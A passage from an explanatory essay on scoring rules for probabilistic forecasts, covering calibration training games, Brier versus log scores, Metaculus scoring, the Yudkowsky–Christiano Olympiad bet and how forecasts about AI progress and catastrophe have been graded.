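Critch explains in *Information scoring* that the score measures how much closer to the truth a listener would move by adopting the forecaster's opinion, so the baseline can be whatever probability the listener starts from, not just 50%. *Bay Area II*, an account of a CFAR workshop, describes a group game that uses the previous player's bet as the baseline. Suppose one player raises the bet from 50% to 80% and the next raises it to 90%. They earn 68 and 17 points respectively if the event happens, and lose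 132 and 100 if it doesn't. Players therefore earn points only for improving on what the group already thought.

### Greenberg's rules for training

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned a free online program for practising calibration, later released as "Calibrate Your Judgment". *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) explains why Spencer Greenberg did not use a standard scoring rule for the program. He thinks people learn fastest when they can tell at a glance whether they did well. Higher Brier scores are worse. A common variant, the quadratic rule, makes higher scores better but awards points to someone who assigned the right answer a probability of only 30%. The log score never rises above zero, and one confident mistake can erase a beginner's total. Greenberg speculates that after a few such losses people would become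 too timid to state high probabilities.

His solution for questions with a right answer is to take a proper rule, subtract what a random guess would have scored, and scale the result so that the best possible score is 10. The amount he subtracts depends on whether the player was right but not on the probability they stated, so the rule stays proper. He applies this to the log score and allows no probability above 99%. On a question with two options the formula is

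10 × log(2p) / log(1.98),

where p is again the probability given to the correct answer. A player who says 99% gains 10 points if right and loses about 57 if wrong.

This is the Credence Calibration Game's rule divided by about ten. It fixes the confusing signs and rules out infinite losses, but a beginner still needs six perfect answers to make up for one confident mistake. If Greenberg is right that large losses make people timid, his own rule should make them somewhat timid too. He bases his preferences on testing with users but doesn't report an experiment comparing how much people learn under different rules.

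For numerical questions, players give a range they think has, say, a 90% chance of containing the answer. The usual proper rules subtract points for the width of the range and for how far it misses the answer. Players can therefore lose points even when their range contains the answer, and they score the same whether the answer falls in the middle or at the edge. Greenberg's testers found this confusing. His replacement rules always give points when the answer is inside the range, and more when it is near the middle, but they are not proper. He openly accepts this in order to have a rule people understand. It seems a serious drawback in a program meant to teach people to state what they believe, since a player can sometimes gain by giving a different range.

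### Log score or Brier score?

Many forecasters report Brier scores anyway. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* explains that this allows comparison between contests, because other people use them too. The blog's author scored 0.21 in the 2025 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and 0.12 in one run by the news site Vox. But the Vox questions were much easier, and the combined forecast of all entrants scored 0.17 in the first contest and about 0.07 in the second. Compared with the crowd, the author did about equally well in both. The shared scale therefore helps less than it seems to. The author subtracts the crowd's score when looking for questions that went well or badly.

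A better argument for the Brier score is that it limits the damage from a slip. In a forecasting tournament, Branwen once accidentally bet that Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, would fall within a month, though he believed the opposite. Under the log score, someone who types 1% when they mean 99% loses 6.6 bits, more than the 80% player above gained over ten questions. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same slip is at most one point before averaging across questions.

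The argument for the log score is that extreme probabilities matter when people act on them. Greenberg notes that it matches the satisfaction of a gambler who values each doubling of their money equally. Suppose each player in the example starts with a dollar and bets all their money on every question at even odds, splitting it between the two answers in proportion to their stated probabilities. After ten questions, the 80% player has $6.87, the 90% player has $4.41, and the ignorant player still has a dollar. The 99% player has nine cents, despite a better Brier score than the ignorant player. Someone who will rely on their 99% forecasts should therefore look at the log score, even if they publish the Brier score for comparison.

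### Does practice carry over?

Trivia practice is useful mainly if it improves judgement elsewhere, since few people need to know which of two billionaires is richer. Critch argues that it might, because people judge how sure they are by feelings that recur even when events don't. A player who learns what their own "70%" feels like could apply that to any subject. He presents this as a hope and invites social scientists to test it. Branwen believes that his thousands of real forecasts improved his calibration, but thinks trivia exercises "only take you so far".

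Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025) ran a roughly analogous experiment with language models in *Credence Calibration Game?*. They first asked four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families to answer benchmark questions and state their confidence. The models then played the credence game on its two-choice questions, receiving their score and a message such as "You are currently overconfident" after each answer. Finally, the models took the benchmarks again with a summary of their game results in the prompt. Their weights never changed, so anything they learned came from the summary.

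The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. Fang and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It fell by 5 to 13 percentage points for every model on both benchmarks. Asking the models to check their own answers, the method used for comparison, lowered it by about 2 points at most. But accuracy also dropped in six of the eight cases, by 1 to 4 points. Those drops don't fit Fang and colleagues' claim that the game only rescales confidence without changing the answers.

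The models also remained badly overconfident on the harder benchmark. After the game, the smaller Llama model got 28% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, with a calibration error of 54 points. Every model's Brier score there was still above 0.38, so each would have done better by giving every answer a 50% chance of being right.

The choice of scoring rule seems to have mattered little. Half the runs used the game's real points, and the other half used a symmetric version in which a wrong answer at 99% loses 99 points instead of 564. The symmetric version isn't proper, since a player who is right more than half the time scores highest by always saying 99%. Calibration still improved under the symmetric version, and in two of the eight cases it improved more than under the real points. The models probably responded to the message that they were overconfident rather than to the incentive in the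 points. Fang and colleagues didn't test a prompt that gave the models this message without the game, so their results can't show whether the game added anything.

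## Scoring forecasts about AI

*A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* includes an AI forecast in its passage about the joke religion of Bayesianity. Yudkowsky imagines someone who is 50% sure that a superintelligent AI built in somebody's basement will take the Sun apart within ten years, and who thinks this is about equally likely to happen on any given day. Ten years contain about 3,650 nights, so the probability s of each sunrise must satisfy s³⁶⁵⁰ = 0.5, which gives about 99.98%.

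If the AI does act, this person loses 37 decibels, having given the event a probability of about 0.019% on the last night. Someone who was 99.999% sure that nothing would happen loses 50. If nothing happens for ten years, the first forecaster loses only 3 decibels in total and the second about 0.2. Yudkowsky adds that people who feel nervous about saying 99.98%, because it seems too high or too low, haven't yet worked out what they anticipate.

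### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, were debating how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. They wanted to bet on a near-term event but struggled to find one they disagreed about. In a discussion with Christiano and Cotra, which the three published as a transcript, Yudkowsky explained that each man thought his own theory fitted the present-day world, so both would extrapolate the same trends and make much the same forecast.

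Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. The IMO Grand Challenge is to build an AI that wins a gold medal there. Yudkowsky put the chance of this happening by the end of 2025 at 16% or higher. Christiano first said 4%, then raised his estimate to 8% after looking through past contests and noticing that solving four problems is sometimes enough for gold.

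Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the stakes. The winner would receive "epistemic credit", meaning a claim on other people's trust instead of money, equal to the difference between the two log scores. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, which is 0.05 bits. Christiano expected to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 bits. Either man would have needed 20 to 25 independent bets like this one to expect a lead of a single bit, and Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio would have been better.

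The two men's forecasts differed slightly. The official Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this requirement was a foolish obstacle and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest to win gold under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. An AI finished in October 2025 could have met Yudkowsky's conditions but not Christiano's. Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" was also too imprecise to score. Christiano invited him to name a higher figure and get more credit if he was right. One commenter chose 30%, at which Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits from a gold medal and lost 0.4 from a failure. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

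In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard. Commenters disagreed at first about whether OpenAI's announcement met the terms, but Christiano confirmed the result and a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", so Yudkowsky won his bit. All the models failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so neither could gain credit from the failure.

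Christiano's post originally said that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was none. A commenter called this "far too strong", since neither man had studied the question for long, and suggested factors more like 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano replied that his figures were correct for a formula that averages several forecasters and reweights them by their results, but agreed that they were unreasonable as advice. People have other evidence about both men, and the bet compared a few hours of thought by each rather than their theories of AI.

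The commenter's objection seems right. One bit is the likelihood ratio between 16% and 8%, and someone with Christiano's outlook could easily have said 16%. Another commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would give an even higher probability. If so, the result is evidence against Christiano's number but doesn't much support Yudkowsky's theory. Christiano expected the result to teach him more about AI than about Yudkowsky. He had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds.

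### Baseline and peer scores

The forecasting website Metaculus uses two main scores, both based on the log score, according to its *Scores FAQ*. On yes-or-no questions, the baseline score follows the same rule as the Credence Calibration Game. The peer score compares forecasters with each other. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, minus the average of the same quantity for everyone else who answered.

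If Yudkowsky and Christiano had been the only two forecasters on a Metaculus question about the Olympiad, they would have scored as follows.

| | Baseline, gold | Baseline, no gold | Peer, gold | Peer, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (16%) | −164 | +75 | +69 | −9 |
| Christiano (8%) | −264 | +88 | −69 | +9 |

Yudkowsky won the bet even though his forecast scored much worse than a 50% forecast would have. The peer score compares forecasters on the same question, so a surprising result that lowers everyone's log score does not by itself lower anyone's peer score. This makes it suitable for comparing people who chose different questions, though it still depends on how good the other forecasters are.

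Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, which limits the loss on a yes-or-no question to 897 baseline points. It also averages each score over the time a question is open. Some questions, such as whether AI will reach some milestone by 2030, can resolve early only as "yes". If the average covered only the time before resolution, a forecaster could gain by saying 99% at the start and lowering the number later. Metaculus therefore assigns a score of zero to the remaining time. In its example, a worker has a 20% chance of being fired this week and a small chance of being fired at the end of the year. Without the correction, the dishonest strategy earns an average of 68 points and the honest one 36. With it, the honest strategy earns 56 and the dishonest one 48.

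On numerical questions, forecasters draw a probability curve over a range of values, and the score depends on the curve's height at the true answer. A flat curve scores zero, and a narrow peak around the true answer scores well above zero.

### Metaculus's record on AI

Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of such forecasts about AI in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's combined forecast averaged a log score of 0.70 relative to a flat curve, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat curve.

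Prieto concludes that Metaculus narrowly beat chance, and suggests that the AI questions were harder or that people put less effort into them. The questions' ranges could also matter. Doubling a range by adding values nobody expects makes the flat curve half as high, so every sensible forecaster gains one bit over it. The gap between 0.70 and 2.17 is therefore only a rough measure of how much worse people are at forecasting AI.

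The average log score also does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Prieto determined this by checking where each answer fell on the forecast curve. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its AI questions and compared two ways of combining forecasts. One was a median that gave recent forecasts more weight. The other gave more weight to people with good records, then made the result more extreme to correct for the usual caution of crowds. On 88 numerical questions, Metaculus used a score that averages the Brier score over every question of the form "will the answer be below x?" The median got 0.096, the adjusted forecast 0.103 and a flat curve 0.172, where lower is better. The median led more clearly on the log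 score, where higher is better, by 0.97 to 0.84.

Metaculus explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and that the adjustment increased this overconfidence. The first score can't exceed 1, so it hardly changes as a bad miss gets worse, while the log score keeps falling. But on 64 yes-or-no questions the adjusted forecast had the better Brier score, 0.182 against 0.207. Someone relying on these forecasts would do well to use the adjusted version for yes-or-no questions and the median for numerical ones, especially if an unlikely value would have serious consequences.

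### Grading the forecasts for 2025

Most published reviews of AI forecasts for 2025 either don't use a proper scoring rule or don't specify which rule they used. The largest survey, run by the website AI Digest, collected forecasts from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with what happened. The last column gives the share of forecasters' 80% ranges that contained the actual result.

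| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
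| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

All 111 ranges for the revenue question were checked against the same outcome, so one surprising year made many of them wrong together. The revenue figure looks like a sign of overconfidence, but the percentages are weaker evidence about calibration than the number of forecasters suggests.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Multiplying the probabilities gives 11.7%, or a log score of −3.1 bits, which is slightly worse than the −3 bits from assigning 50% to each.

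Epoch AI reports that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2 but doesn't name the scoring rule. People who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark results did little to show which view was more accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next survey, says that Eli Lifland, who works at the project, stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes. Three of his colleagues came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413.

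The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The organisation's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that events overall moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had software-repair scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

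This is a sensible way to correct a schedule, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because the scenario gave single values without probabilities. The result also depends on the averaging method. The reviewers averaged by category because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 0.75. The reviewers judged most of the scenario's verbal predictions to be on pace, though they admit that some were already true when they published the scenario. Under the log score, predicting something already true adds almost nothing to a forecaster's lead over a rival.

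Other reviews count successes. The State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027 and finds three major predictions on track, one wrong and four undecided. Readers can check these verdicts, but a forecaster can raise their hit rate by choosing easier predictions.

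Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she informally reviewed her answers and concluded she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too low on revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 are easier to score because many include a range. One is for the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully in half of its attempts. Cotra's median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

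Those figures leave a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. Such a result would score −0.7 bits, and one above or below that range would score −2.3. Comparing this score with another forecaster's would require that person's probabilities for the same three ranges.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has influenced many people's expectations about AI without entering contests like these. In May 2022 a forecaster called Jotto999 criticised him on LessWrong in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Yudkowsky had mocked others for slowly adopting views about AI that he said he had reached years earlier. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no public record of scored forecasts, so nobody could check whether he was better than the forecasters on Metaculus. A reply the next day linked to the Olympiad bet, which was then unresolved.

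A month later Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people relied too heavily on Yudkowsky's high estimates of AI risk. Garfinkel described Yudkowsky's record as mixed. Around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. A few years later he thought his own small team might build superhuman AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky objected to the use of beliefs he had held at about twenty and later rejected. Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned Yudkowsky's age, and that the nanotechnology forecast was still informative because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current forecast about AI.

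The log score can't settle this argument because most of the statements came without probabilities. A critic's list of misses and a defender's list of hits can both be accurate. The Olympiad bet is better evidence because both men accepted the question and the numbers beforehand. Metaculus's forecasters had also given the official Grand Challenge about 8% in 2021, though their question included the open-source condition. So Yudkowsky has at least one result in his favour that Jotto999 couldn't have counted. But he too thought the gold medal unlikely, and a log-score advantage of one bit is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill.

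Yudkowsky has a reason for making few such forecasts. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he compared the arrival of human-level AI to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he thought nobody could have predicted from earlier trends in travel. As in his exchange with Ngo, this argument may explain why his theory makes few near-term predictions, but it leaves other people with little to score.

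### Forecasts that are hard to score

Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score, even in a scenario as detailed as *AI 2027*, which predicted that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader of the AI Futures Project's review took this to mean daily or weekly, and so gave the prediction only a B or B−. The scenario could have prevented this by giving a number of updates per year and a probability.

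Numerical forecasts can still be misleading if they depend on each other, as Branwen's predictions about *Evangelion* did. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, 5% that an AI would outdo the best human experts in every field, 2.5% that AIs could survive without people, and 0.5% that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems. She thought automated research was the main route to the other three, so if it doesn't happen, they probably won't either. Adding up the scores would then give her a penalty of 0.27 bits, compared with 0.15 for the first forecast alone.

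The same problem affects the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related near-term events. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, while the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts' total log score was therefore 4.1 bits higher, a likelihood ratio of 17. But rapid progress in language models raised all three results, so this is closer to one success than three. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found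 the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If the catastrophe happens, the concerned group's forecast scores 7.4 bits better, but there may be no survivors to score it. If it doesn't happen, the sceptical group's forecast scores 0.3 bits better, but this can't be confirmed until 2100.

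The log score is improper in practice if forecasters are scored only when people survive. Suppose a forecaster believes a catastrophe has probability p and reports q. The expected score is (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0 for any p < 1. The forecaster in Yudkowsky's sunrise example avoids this problem only because Laplace keeps score in the afterlife, where a forecast can be scored even if no one survives.

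Christiano ran into the difficulty when he and Yudkowsky discussed a bet on whether the world economy would grow very fast before AI ended the world. He suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked close, for example if the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying out just before the end, under somewhat arbitrary conditions, was unsatisfying.

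The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. People can score those forecasts without waiting to see whether humanity survives, if both sides agree beforehand on what each answer would imply. But the groups start far apart, and a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, or 7.7 bits, to move from 0.12% to 20%.
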